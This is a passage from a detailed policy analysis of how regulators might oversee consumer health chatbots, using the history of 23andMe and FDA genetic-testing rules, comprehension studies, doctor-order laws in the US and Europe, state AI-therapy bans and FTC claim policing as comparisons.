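Many companies build health products on someone else's foundation model and may know little about how its developer trained it or when it will change. The FDA therefore suggests that developers could voluntarily send the agency a confidential file on their model. The file might describe the training data, known failures in healthcare, test results for different groups of patients, and the developer's promises to give notice of updates. A company using the model could then refer the FDA to the file without seeing its contents.

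The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each company would still have to prove that its own product works. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The file would also do little for the biggest consumer products. OpenAI, for example, makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so it already has the information, and the only thing missing is a legal duty to share it.

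### What doctors, companies and patients want

The public sent in more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The sharpest disagreement is about how much of the consumer market the FDA should regulate.

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, wants oversight that depends on risk and leaves room for responsible innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and foundation model developers, also supports the two measures of risk, but it wants objective criteria and worked examples so that similar products are treated alike. It warns that sharp boundaries between risk levels would encourage companies to design products to qualify for a lower level rather than to reduce the danger.

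The Chamber also opposes treating a tool as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. This contrast is a good reason to consider what a tool does as well as who uses it, but it doesn't answer the FDA's concern, because a patient is still less likely than a doctor to notice a wrong recommendation.

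The FDA's paper largely leaves out commercial chatbots. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more FDA oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring but considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

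In November 2025, the FDA's advisers met to discuss hypothetical therapy chatbots for people with depression. RAPS reported that they hesitated to recommend one for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight, and that they also worried about selling one over the counter.

### Has the FDA cleared a generative AI device?

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Yet the start-up UpDoc advertises a diabetes app as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* confirms that the agency cleared the app on 23 December 2025.

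The two statements probably use different meanings of "generative AI device". UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The prescribing doctor sets an insulin plan, and a fixed algorithm calculates each dose from it. The language model only handles the conversation, according to the law firm Steptoe. The FDA classified the app as a drug dose calculator. So the FDA has cleared a product that contains a language model, but apparently none in which the model makes the medical decision.

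This design avoids most of the problems that make chatbots hard to regulate. An examiner can check the algorithm against the doctor's plan, because the same readings and the same plan always lead to the same dose. The language model could still misstate the instruction or misunderstand the patient, but testers know what the correct message was. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records that the company also applied for a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes so that the company can make them without a new submission.

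The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, whereas more than two and a half years passed between 23andMe's first application in 2012 and the Bloom syndrome decision. UpDoc's clearance was faster partly because dose calculators already existed, so UpDoc could claim to be equivalent to a product on the market. A chatbot that answers any health question has no such precedent.

Other companies are mostly avoiding products that the FDA might regulate. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", so many companies are building administrative tools until the rules are clearer.

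### Why 3,000 perfect answers are not enough

If a chatbot makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 cases, the chance that it gets through *n* test cases without one is 0.999ⁿ. This is about 90% for 100 cases, 37% for 1,000 and 5% for about 3,000. A company that wants to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 cases with no errors. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,700 cases in total.

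The company could manage that once, but it may have to repeat the test for each use and each group of users. A chatbot that answers questions about chest pain safely may still give unsafe advice about medicines in pregnancy, and it may fail people who aren't fluent in English. If the company tests ten uses in five groups, it needs 50 sets of 3,000 cases, or 150,000 cases. A clinician who spent five minutes checking each answer would need 12,500 hours, more than six years of full-time work. The company might have to repeat all of this for a new version of the model.

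If the chatbot performs similarly across groups, statisticians can pool some of the results, which reduces the number of test cases needed. A regulator might also accept an error rate of 1 in 100 for less dangerous advice, which takes only about 300 cases with no errors to show. AI models can play the patients and grade the answers at little cost, but the Oxford study showed that simulated patients can't entirely replace human users.

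23andMe did not meet the 1-in-1,000 standard with its Bloom syndrome samples either. Even if the chip read all 123 samples in the larger study correctly, that would rule out only an error rate above about 2.4%. So few samples could still be informative because the chip uses the same chemistry to read the same DNA position in every customer. They would be less informative for a chatbot, because two people with chest pain may describe it very differently.

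For now, chatbots' error rate may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the test. In the July benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 gave too little urgency to 8% of emergencies. If that is its true error rate, it would have a 95% chance of failing within the first 36 cases.

### What a chatbot could prove

The genetic testing controls work well for a chatbot with one defined job, such as UpDoc, but most of them stop working when users can ask about anything.

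| Control from genetic testing | Narrow function, such as insulin instructions | Open-ended health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against a trusted standard | Works, because the doctor's plan determines the right dose | Works only for sampled questions, and experts may disagree about the answers |
| Published support for each claim | Works, because the company can list the claims | Fails, because nobody can list them |
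| Limits on claims | Works if the software reliably refuses other subjects | Fails, because the wide range of subjects is the point of the product |
| Required warnings | Works | Easy to display, but does not make the advice less directive |
| Tested comprehension | Works for a small set of messages | Works only for sampled conversations |
| Exemption from repeat review | Works for changes the company can plan and test | Weak, because a new model may change any answer |

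A company could still usefully show how well an open-ended chatbot handles a fixed list of dangerous situations, such as chest pain, signs of a stroke, suicidal thoughts and requests to change a medicine dose, and repeat the tests with untrained users after every major update. This would resemble 23andMe's authorisation, which covered three BRCA variants but not the other thousand. The company would have to be just as clear that passing tests on 20 emergencies is little evidence of how the chatbot would handle a different one.

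A drawback of strictly reviewing narrow products is that people can turn to unreviewed ones instead. In 2013, 23andMe's customers could take their raw data to websites the FDA had not reviewed. Similarly, someone whose insulin app won't answer questions about chest pain can ask ChatGPT.

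## Did customers understand their results, and did the feared harm occur?

Most customers understood most of their genetic results, and few became seriously distressed. But the studies were too small, and their participants too well educated, to rule out the rare, serious mistakes that worried the FDA most. For chatbots, there are individual stories of both harm and benefit, but no good figures for how often either happens.

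### How 23andMe tested its reports

Innolitics reproduces the FDA's summary of the comprehension study behind the 2017 reports. 23andMe recruited people at six sites across the United States to match the population by sex, age, ethnicity and education. Each participant went through an educational module, then answered questions about a sample report while a moderator watched. They could look at the report as they answered, so the study tested whether people could find and interpret the information rather than remember it.

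The study used seven sample reports, five on hereditary thrombophilia, one on a lung and liver condition, and one on G6PD deficiency, an enzyme shortage that can cause anaemia. These represented all ten conditions, so the study did not cover the Alzheimer's report. The pass mark was 90% for each concept, averaged across the reports.

| Concept | Average correct | Lowest score on any one report |
|---|---|---|
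| Test results | 91.4% | 88.1% |
| Purpose of the test | 90.1% | 84.3% |
| Limitations of the test | 90.9% | 86.1% |
| Relevance of ethnicity | 93.6% | 89.9% |
| Meaning of the results | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| Other risk factors | 92.0% | 87.3% |
| Inheritance | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| Appropriate follow-up | 91.4% | 84.3% |

Every concept passed, but 14 of the 48 individual scores were below 90%. The lowest, 73.3%, was for a G6PD report about someone who was not at risk but could pass a variant on to their children. 23andMe explained that this report had to cover more ideas than the others, and promised to expand its list of frequently asked questions.

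The company also excluded 70 of the 764 participants because moderators noticed that they had not read through the report. This makes sense for testing whether the text is clear, but plenty of real customers skim too. "Purpose of the test" passed only narrowly. If the company had counted those 70 people, about 89% of them would have needed to answer correctly to keep the average at 90%.

The company did not run a separate study of the BRCA report, where a misunderstanding could be most dangerous. In 2018 it relied on the 2017 results, according to Innolitics. When it applied to add 41 variants, it submitted customer service records instead. Fewer than 0.1% of the customers who viewed each cancer report had contacted the company about something they might have misunderstood, and the company had recorded no adverse events. The FDA considered this inconclusive, because customers who misunderstand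 a report may not realise it. It cleared the new variants anyway because it judged that the report carried enough warnings.

MedTech Dive quoted a 23andMe executive as saying that studies submitted to the FDA had shown "that customers understand their reports". That is fair for the reports the company tested, but generous given the evidence on BRCA.

### How real customers read their reports

The largest outside check came from the Impact of Personal Genomics (PGen) study, which enrolled new customers of 23andMe and Pathway Genomics in 2012. In *How Well Do Customers … Comprehend Genetic Test Results?*, Ostergren, Gornick and colleagues (2015) gave 1,030 of these customers sample reports in the format used by the company that tested them. One researcher worked for 23andMe, but the US National Institutes of Health paid for the study and the academics made the final decisions.

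Customers answered 79.1% of the questions correctly on average. Nearly all (97%) understood that a carrier's children could inherit a variant, but only 64% knew that when both parents carry a variant for phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder, their child has a 25% chance of having it. Only 59% recognized that an obese man in another example had a slightly below-average genetic risk of diabetes. Many apparently let his weight influence their answer, although the question was only about his genes.

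These scores don't show that 23andMe's later study was too easy, because the company had rewritten its reports by then and the PGen researchers marked strictly. A customer who answered "somewhat higher" when the correct answer was "much higher" got no credit.

The most striking difference was between the two companies' customers. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, the researchers found that one group had about a thirteenth of the other's odds of scoring above the median. Part of this gap may come from the questions, which the researchers had adapted to each company's reports, but it suggests that how a company presents results matters a great deal. The public never learned which company did better, because the researchers had agreed not to publish comparisons that could give either one a commercial advantage. A regulator that commissions similar research on chatbots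 should refuse such a condition.

Customers' confidence in their understanding of genetics did not predict their scores once the researchers accounted for knowledge and numeracy. Asking chatbot users whether they understood the advice would probably be just as uninformative.

### Did people treat a negative BRCA result as an all-clear?

Some customers misunderstood their results. A doctor writing for KevinMD (2018) described a patient, "Jane", who thought 23andMe had shown that she had no BRCA mutations. The test had checked only three variants, which are most common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, and Jane was not of Jewish descent. Andrea Forman, a genetic counsellor at Fox Chase Cancer Center, worried more about customers with negative results than about those with positive ones, according to *23andMe Health Report Concerns Linger* (2019).

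Case reports like Jane's don't show how common the mistake is. The most direct evidence comes from 23andMe itself. *Dealing with the unexpected* (Francke, Dijamco and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 31 customers who had tested negative for the three variants. One woman thought her risk had fallen, but none believed it was zero or well below average. This is encouraging, but the company had invited 160 such customers, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in genetics than the rest. Even in a random sample, finding no cases among 31 people would be compatible with a true rate of about 9%.

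A second study suggests that people may understand a test's limits without acting on them. *Targeted BRCA1/2 population screening among Ashkenazi Jewish individuals* (Morgan, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for the same three variants, offered through hospitals instead of a consumer company. After an online lesson, participants answered an average of 90% of the knowledge questions correctly. The researchers advised those with a worrying personal or family history of cancer to have a fuller test if their result was negative. Of the 630 such people who answered a survey 12 weeks later, 23 (3.7%) had done so. Some of the other 607 may have had the test later or been put off by the cost, so this does not show that they felt falsely reassured. Still, a company could pass a comprehension study with a score of 90% even if very few customers followed its advice.

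A negative result gives most people little reason for reassurance, even now that the report covers 44 variants. Suppose 1 in 400 people of European descent has a harmful BRCA variant and the test can detect 35% of those variants, which is about the middle of the FDA's range. Among 400,000 customers, 1,000 would have a harmful variant, and the test would find 350 of them and miss 650. A customer with a negative result would still have about a 1 in 615 chance of having one, compared with 1 in 400 before the test.

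Positive results, by contrast, helped some families. Francke and colleagues also interviewed 32 customers with a BRCA variant, 25 of whom had not known about it. None reported extreme distress. Thirty relatives got tested as a result, and 13 of them also had a variant. In a later study by 23andMe (2020), 21% of customers with one of the three variants reported no Jewish ancestry, and without a history of cancer they would probably not have qualified for clinical testing.

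### Did results cause anxiety or change behaviour?

The best-known study is by Bloss, Schork and Topol (2011), of the Scripps research institute in California. *Internet-Based Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing*, a systematic review, describes the participants as 3,639 employees, relatives and patients of Scripps Health who bought a test at a discount. The test came from Navigenics, one of the companies whose predictions had conflicted with 23andMe's.

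About six months later, the 2,037 people who completed the follow-up were no more anxious on average than before the test. Around 90% showed no distress about their results. Their fat intake and exercise had not changed, and they were not having more screening tests. Their anxiety still had not risen after a year, when fewer than 3% reported any distress about the test, according to *Integrating big data and actionable health coaching to optimize wellness*.

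Hollands and colleagues (2016, *BMJ*) combined the results of 18 studies to see whether telling people their genetic risk led them to live more healthily. They found no clear effect on smoking, diet or exercise. For example, people who learned their genetic risk had 0.92 times the usual odds of quitting smoking, with a plausible range of 0.63 to 1.35. They found no increase in depression or anxiety either, but they rated most of the evidence as low quality.

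Customers showed very little of the panic that critics had predicted. But most also did nothing that would prevent disease, even though companies had sold the tests as a first step towards prevention.

### Was the FDA overcautious?

The geneticist Robert Green and the law professor Nita Farahany argued in *Nature* in 2014 that the FDA had restricted consumer tests because of harms that were largely hypothetical, when research on actual customers had found little sign of them. Green had helped lead some of that research, the PGen study. He had also run experiments in which people who learned their genetic risk of Alzheimer's disease were no more anxious or depressed a year later than people who did not.

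Green and Farahany were largely right about distress. Their argument is weaker on dangerous decisions, because average effects can hide rare, serious mistakes. If 1 customer in 10,000 made a disastrous decision, there would be 100 such cases among a million customers, but a study of 2,037 people would have about an 82% chance of including none. The Scripps study also lost 44% of its enrollees to follow-up, and its test covered common variants with small effects, not the BRCA variants that the FDA had singled out.

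The PGen study examined one of the agency's specific fears, that customers would change their medication without consulting a health professional. Carere and colleagues (2017) reported that 54 of 961 participants had changed or started a prescription medicine because of their results, and that 45 of the 54 had consulted a professional about it. The other nine were about 1% of participants. Nobody knows whether any of them came to harm, but at the same rate, more than 9,000 in a million customers would change or start a medicine without professional advice.

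Early customers were also unusually well educated. In the PGen comprehension study, 79% were college graduates, and Ostergren and colleagues warned that misunderstandings could increase as tests reached a wider public. The tests were about to reach that public when the FDA stepped in. 23andMe was advertising its test on television for $99 as part of a campaign to sign up a million customers (Annas and Elias, 2014, *23andMe and the FDA*).

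The research on customers' reactions also could not resolve the FDA's main complaint, that 23andMe had not shown its results to be correct. A customer can react calmly to a false result and still make a bad decision because of it. The FDA had good reason to demand evidence before 23andMe sold reports on BRCA and drug response. It is harder to justify stopping all the health reports at once, including those on minor risks that customers mostly ignored.

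### What is known about harm and benefit from chatbots?

Users seem to trust chatbots more than they should. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people medical answers written either by doctors or by an early AI model. Participants could not reliably tell them apart, and found even the inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors'. Newer models make fewer mistakes but write more fluently, so the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

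Disclaimers are unlikely to solve this. Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested successive generations of AI models and found that the share of medical answers that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. They did not measure whether anyone noticed the disclaimers. 23andMe's experience suggests that many people would miss them, since about 9% of its participants did not read through the report even with a moderator watching.

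Doctors have published a few cases of injury or delayed care. In one from 2025, a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut out table salt consulted ChatGPT, then replaced the salt with sodium bromide for three months. He was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish exactly what ChatGPT had told him. In an earlier case from Switzerland, a man with symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, often called a mini-stroke, delayed getting care after ChatGPT suggested a less serious explanation. Lawsuits make further allegations, most of which courts have not yet tested.

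Some stories of benefit are equally striking. In 2023 the American programme *Today* reported on a boy with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors in three years. His mother typed the details of his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis.

We can't estimate from these cases how often chatbots harm or help people. If ChatGPT seriously harmed one in every million people who asked it about their health each week, there would be about 300 victims a week, and very few of them would probably appear in journals. The same is true of people whom a chatbot sends to hospital just in time. The survey estimate of 14 million Americans skipping care is closer to a rate, but it counts missed visits rather than injuries.

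The argument that chatbots help people without a doctor has a similar gap. These people clearly use chatbots, but showing a benefit would require comparing their health with that of similar people who had no chatbot. A trial could offer a health chatbot to a random half of the patients on a long waiting list, then check both groups' medical records a year later for late diagnoses and unnecessary emergency visits. It would need very many patients to detect rare harms.

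### The cost to everyone else

Babic, Gerke and colleagues anticipated much of this before ChatGPT existed, in *Direct-to-Consumer Medical Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2021). They argued that regulators should treat medical AI for consumers differently from medical AI for doctors, and should study how people actually use it as well as how accurate it is. Consumers tend to know less than doctors about medicine and statistics, and they are cautious about their health, so they will often act on a false alarm. Each decision may be sensible for the person making it, but together these decisions can burden hospitals and insurers, so Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to consider the social costs of widespread use.

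How easily and often people can use a product matters more for chatbots than for genetic tests, which most people take once. Suppose a chatbot raises a false alarm in 2% of conversations about symptoms. Someone who has 50 such conversations in a year has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. A million such users would get about a million false alarms a year. If one in five led to a doctor's appointment, that would be 200,000 unnecessary appointments.

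The total could also fall, because a chatbot that correctly tells people to stay at home saves appointments. Babic and colleagues give a good reason to measure the net effect, but not to assume it is bad. But the FDA reviews whether a device is safe and effective for the people who use it, and doesn't normally weigh the burden on the health system. Health services and insurers may be better placed to do this research, since they already have records of who came in and what was wrong with them.

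### Can a company test comprehension of a conversation?

23andMe could write its comprehension questions in advance because everyone with the same result read the same report. Chatbot users each read something different, but most conversations about symptoms should leave them knowing a few of the same things. Researchers can ask about those things however the chatbot worded its answers.

| Concept in 23andMe's study | Question for a chatbot user |
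|---|---|
| Meaning of the results | What does the chatbot think is wrong, and how sure is it? |
| Limitations of the test | What could it not check? |
| Other risk factors | What new symptom would make this more urgent? |
| Appropriate follow-up | Where should you go for care, and how soon? |

A clinician who had read the conversation would mark the answers. The study would need separate scores for whether the user understood the advice and whether the advice was right, because a user can fully understand dangerous advice. The company should also count people who skim. It should contact participants later to see what they did, because few people in the BRCA study by Morgan and colleagues went on to have the recommended test.

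A large company could afford this. Testing 100 people for each of 20 common or dangerous situations would take 2,000 participants, not many more than the Oxford user study had. A group of 100 gives only a rough estimate, since a score of 90% would be compatible with a true figure from about 83% to 94%. 23andMe's groups were about the same size.

Unlike a printed report, a chatbot can also check each user's understanding. Doctors do this with a method called "teach-back", in which they ask the patient to explain the plan in their own words and then correct any mistakes. A chatbot could do the same whenever it recommends urgent care or discusses a change of medicine. Outside researchers would have to check how it grades the answers, since the company would otherwise be judging its own product. They would also need to follow up with users who close the app without answering, because those may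 be the ones who misunderstood.

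## What happens when the law requires a professional between the product and the consumer?

Several governments have required customers to go through a doctor to get a genetic test, instead of testing whether customers understand the results by themselves. American companies often met this requirement by paying doctors to approve orders from people they had never met, and many French people bought their tests abroad. Requiring a professional could still make health chatbots safer, but only at the few points where the professional has time to examine the case.

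### New York and California in 2008

Federal law lets each state decide who may order a laboratory test. In New York, a doctor or other authorised professional had to place the order, and the laboratory could not send the patient the result without the professional's written consent. The laboratory also needed a state permit and had to supply evidence of clinical validity, which federal laboratory rules don't require. *Risk and Responsibility*, a 2012 law review article, reports that New York sent letters to 26 companies between November 2007 and June 2008. *States crack down on online gene tests* (HealthLeaders Media, 2008) reports that some of the letters threatened fines and jail.

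California ordered 13 companies to stop selling genetic tests on 9 June 2008. A blog post, *US - California's "Cease & Desist" Letters* (2008), reproduces the start of the letter, which cited the companies for operating without a state laboratory licence and selling tests without a doctor's order. Companies could sell a few kinds of test directly to the public, but the letter said "Genetics tests are NOT exempt". Fines could reach $3,000 a day, or $10,000 if the state found an immediate danger to residents.

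23andMe and Navigenics kept selling. They said they already complied because they used state-certified laboratories and a doctor's services for the orders, according to MIT Technology Review's *Genetic-Testing Fight Continues*. In August, California licensed both companies. The state had questioned how much the doctors did, but *Risk and Responsibility* concludes that the state accepted a doctor on the company's staff.

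Kathy Hudson of Johns Hopkins University dismissed this arrangement as "some doc on the payroll at Genes R Us". Teneille Brown argued in a 2008 commentary for Stanford Law School that if a single doctor could review every order, either the company had few customers or the review was perfunctory. Nobody seems to have published how many orders these doctors refused, which would be the simplest evidence of whether they protected anyone.

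The licence was a more serious check than the doctor's order, because California reviewed how the two companies analysed the DNA. It found that their procedures were based on current scientific literature. But the following year Ng and her colleagues found that the same two companies often gave the same person conflicting predictions. A state that checks each company separately can approve two defensible methods that give conflicting results.

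New York was stricter. 23andMe's customers there had to leave the state to give a saliva sample, according to a news article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Navigenics got a New York permit in 2010 and switched to selling through doctors and employers, which made it the only company of its kind with approval in all 50 states. It stopped taking orders in 2012 after a larger company bought it. deCODE, which still sold directly to consumers in many states, left the market the same year, so Navigenics's exit doesn't show that the doctor requirement made its business fail.

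SACGHS's *Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing* (2010), a report by a federal advisory committee, counted 25 states that limited or forbade the tests and warned that internet sales made a ban difficult to enforce. Virginia instead let people order tests themselves but required the results to carry a notice in bold type telling them to consult their doctor.

### When a doctor's signature replaces evidence

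A doctor's order can even reduce oversight. Spector-Bagdady and Pike describe how many companies either added a doctor's order or closed after the FDA's letters of 2010 and 2011. The order made a product look more like an ordinary laboratory-developed test, which the FDA mostly left alone. In 2019 the genealogy company Ancestry used this model for its AncestryHealth reports. An outside network of doctors approved the orders, and Ancestry did not seek the FDA authorisation that 23andMe had needed. A doctor's order could therefore replace an independent review of the report with little more than a signature.

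New York and California found a better way to connect the two safeguards by letting people get a test without going through a doctor if the FDA has approved it for over-the-counter sale. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, extends this to other tests with the same purpose if the laboratory running the test has the right state permit. A company can therefore avoid the doctor requirement by proving that its product works without a doctor.

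### What Germany, France, the EU and the UK chose

Germany gave the doctor a real job. Its Genetic Diagnostics Act, set out in Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Gesetz über genetische Untersuchungen bei Menschen* (2009), allows only doctors to carry out genetic tests for medical purposes. If the test predicts a future disease or looks for carrier status, the doctor must also have a specialist qualification in genetics. The process has several steps:

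1. The doctor explains what the test can show, what risks come with knowing the result, and that the patient may choose not to know it.
2. The patient gets time to think, then consents in writing.
3. For a predictive test, a qualified doctor counsels the patient both before the test and after the result.
4. The laboratory reports only to the doctor, who gives the result to the patient.

Patients can waive the counselling in writing, but only after receiving written information about what it would cover. They cannot waive the doctor's involvement, so the law rules out the American arrangement, in which the doctor approved an order and the customer then read the result alone.

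The quality of the counselling is less certain. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group critical of genetic technology, doubts that the required training prepares doctors for the psychological and social questions the law expects them to discuss.

Counsellors are also scarce. The GAO counted about 4,700 certified genetic counsellors in the United States in 2019. If each of 23andMe's roughly 15 million customers had needed one half-hour session, every counsellor would have had about 3,200 extra clients, or 1,600 hours of work. Spread over the company's 18 years, that is a little more than two weeks of work a year. Universal counselling was therefore possible, though it would have been expensive and meant longer waits for patients with serious family histories.

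France went furthest. Its civil code allows genetic tests only for medical care, scientific research and a few official purposes such as criminal investigations. Someone who carries out a forbidden test faces a year in prison and a €15,000 fine, and since 2011 the buyer has faced a €3,750 fine. Natalia Pouzyreff, a member of parliament, reports in *Proposition de loi visant à garantir le droit d'accès aux origines personnelles* (2026) that French courts convicted fewer than five people for all these offences combined from 2020 to 2024. Yet a 2019 estimate puts purchases at 100,000 to 200,000 a year. Even at the lower figure, there was fewer than one conviction for every 100,000 tests.

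Most of these buyers wanted to trace their ancestry, so the figures are weaker evidence of how well the ban stops health tests. Pouzyreff argues that the ban has left France unable to check the tests' quality or control where the DNA data goes. She proposed legalising genealogy tests while keeping consumer tests for disease illegal, but a parliamentary committee rejected the main article of her proposal in May 2026.

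The EU's 2017 regulation on diagnostic tests, which took effect in 2022, requires much less than German law. When healthcare providers use a genetic test, member states must ensure that the patient receives relevant information about it and has "appropriate access to counselling" if it predicts a disease that doctors generally consider untreatable. The European Parliament had wanted to make a doctor's involvement and counselling compulsory, but the final text lets each country decide whether to adopt stricter rules, including on consent.

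The United Kingdom considered restrictions but did not impose them. In 2003 its Human Genetics Commission, which advised the government, recommended stricter controls but not a legal ban. In 2010 the commission published voluntary principles under which companies would offer counselling before and after tests for inherited disorders. The government abolished the commission two years later. 23andMe began selling health reports in Britain in December 2014, while the FDA's order still prevented it from selling them to new American customers.

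Comparing Britain and Germany would be useful, but nobody seems to have measured whether Germans made fewer harmful decisions than Britons, or how many useful diagnoses they missed.

### State limits on AI therapy

American states have started to apply similar rules to chatbots, mostly in mental health. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling but can't let it conduct therapy, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000.

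Nevada passed a law in June 2025 against AI systems that provide what would count as professional mental healthcare if a person did it, with fines of up to $15,000. Utah chose to regulate the products instead of banning them. Besides its disclosure and privacy rules, it gives companies a legal defence if they follow a written safety policy, which must involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot. (Laws against chatbots that pose as licensed professionals target a false claim, not the missing professional.)

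These bans are hard to apply to general assistants. OpenAI doesn't advertise ChatGPT as a therapist, but people can talk to it about depression. By September 2025 the therapy app Ash had blocked users in Illinois, who could still use ChatGPT. The law may therefore remove products designed for therapy while leaving general assistants available. As with the French ban, nobody has shown where the users went or whether they were better off.

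### What the FDA's advisers wanted a clinician to do

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's advisers discussed what a clinician should do when a chatbot provides therapy. The agency asked them to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who don't want to see a therapist. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reports that some members thought it could be useful while patients waited for an appointment. Others wanted a clinician to review the conversations and take over when necessary.

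Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist, said that if he prescribed such a chatbot, he would need regular reports on how the patient was doing. Monitoring a patient this way is much more demanding than approving an order, but a doctor's decision at the start of treatment can't protect someone who becomes suicidal in the third week.

The panel was more worried about an over-the-counter version. Goodman would limit it to mild depression. Omer Liran of Cedars-Sinai Medical Center pointed out that the chatbot would not call emergency services if a user was in danger. Members wanted randomised trials run independently of the developer, and one asked for years of safety data on thousands of people. They were most cautious about children, though the chair called the lack of care for young people "incredibly unfair".

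The panel only advises the FDA, and it was discussing a hypothetical product. Its answers are better evidence of what clinicians would accept than of what works.

### How EU and UK device rules treat health chatbots

European device law doesn't generally require a professional between a chatbot and its user. The rules that apply depend on what the maker intends the software to do. Under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, such as a symptom checker sold to the public, falls at least into class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale.

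General-purpose software is not a device under the regulation, even if people use it in a healthcare setting. The maker's labels, instructions and advertising largely determine the intended purpose, but the FDA can also consider what the maker knows about how people use the product. A disclaimer may therefore protect a general assistant better in Europe than in the United States. OpenAI left the EU and the UK out of its January launch of ChatGPT Health, but Europeans could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms.

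The UK draws a similar line. In a 2023 blog post, its device regulator, the MHRA, wrote that a language model is likely to be a medical device if it is developed or adapted for medical purposes, or if its developer claims that it can serve them. A general-purpose model with no medical claims probably isn't. British rules have also put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where the maker certifies its own product.

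### Where a professional could really review the case

A law requiring a professional to check every health conversation would be unworkable. Suppose the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week have one conversation each, and a clinician needs five minutes to review it. The reviews would take 25 million hours a week, or the work of 625,000 full-time clinicians. The United States has about a million practising doctors. If the chatbot referred 1% of the conversations to clinicians, 6,250 of them could do the work.

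The difficulty is choosing the right 1%.

| When a professional steps in | What they would check | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before a prescription or a change of dose | The user's history and other medicines | Advice about medicines already in the house |
| When the chatbot suspects an emergency | Whether the user needs an ambulance | Emergencies that the chatbot doesn't recognise |
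| When a user mentions suicide | Whether the user is in immediate danger | Users who hide how they feel |
| After a serious test result | Whether the result needs confirming | Results that the chatbot wrongly calls harmless |

The law can most easily require a professional for prescribing, because users can't get the medicine without someone's authorisation. In UpDoc's insulin app, a doctor already sets the plan that the software follows. In January 2026 Utah announced a bolder experiment, in which software from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software acted alone. Even if they found no mistakes in those 250, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, so they would need to keep checking a sample of later renewals.

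Emergencies are harder, because the chatbot has to recognise one before a clinician hears about it. ChatGPT still missed some emergencies in the July benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, and a reviewer who saw only the cases it flagged would probably never see the ones it missed.

The company would probably pay the reviewers, as 23andMe paid its doctor, so a regulator should check that they can and do say no. It could publish how many cases they refuse and how long they spend on each one. It could also slip in invented cases with a dangerous mistake, such as a drug the patient is allergic to, and count how many the reviewers catch.

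### The cost to people without a doctor

Requiring a doctor also excludes people the product would have helped. Most of the BRCA carriers Francke and colleagues interviewed learned of their variant from 23andMe, and a doctor following the usual criteria for clinical testing might have refused to test some of them.

How much people lose when a state restricts chatbots depends on what they would do instead. Someone who can't afford a therapist may get no help at all if the state bans a chatbot they can afford. Craven reports that Liran accepted this argument at the FDA panel, but only where a chatbot does more good than harm. For questions about symptoms, the loss might be smaller than it seems, because people in the Oxford experiment did at least as well without a chatbot. But those chatbots date from 2024, and people would lose more if newer ones work better than an internet search.

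The case for requiring a professional is therefore strongest for prescriptions and treating severe depression, where a mistake can kill and a clinician can monitor the patient over time. It is weak for a question about a cough or a cholesterol result. If a law requires a clinician, it should make the company provide one on the spot, because telling users to see their own doctor doesn't help people who don't have one.

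## What can be done by policing claims after a product is on sale?

Regulators can force a company to stop making a specific false promise, but in genetic testing they acted years after sales began, and the companies paid little. The same approach works against chatbots that pose as doctors and companies that exaggerate what their chatbots can do. It works less well when a chatbot simply gives bad advice, so states and injured users are now suing over what chatbots tell people and how companies design them.

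### What the FTC can demand

The FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

A company needs good evidence for a health claim before making it, a requirement lawyers call substantiation. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a supplement fails to treat diabetes, only that the seller lacked adequate evidence that it works. The requirement also covers products that aren't medical devices, so the FTC can act against a chatbot's seller without settling whether the FDA has authority over the chatbot.

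The FTC has much less power to make a company pay. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the law the agency usually used to sue companies lets it get an order stopping the conduct, but not recover customers' money. The agency can still seek money by slower routes, or when a company breaks an existing order or certain rules.

### The two genetic cases

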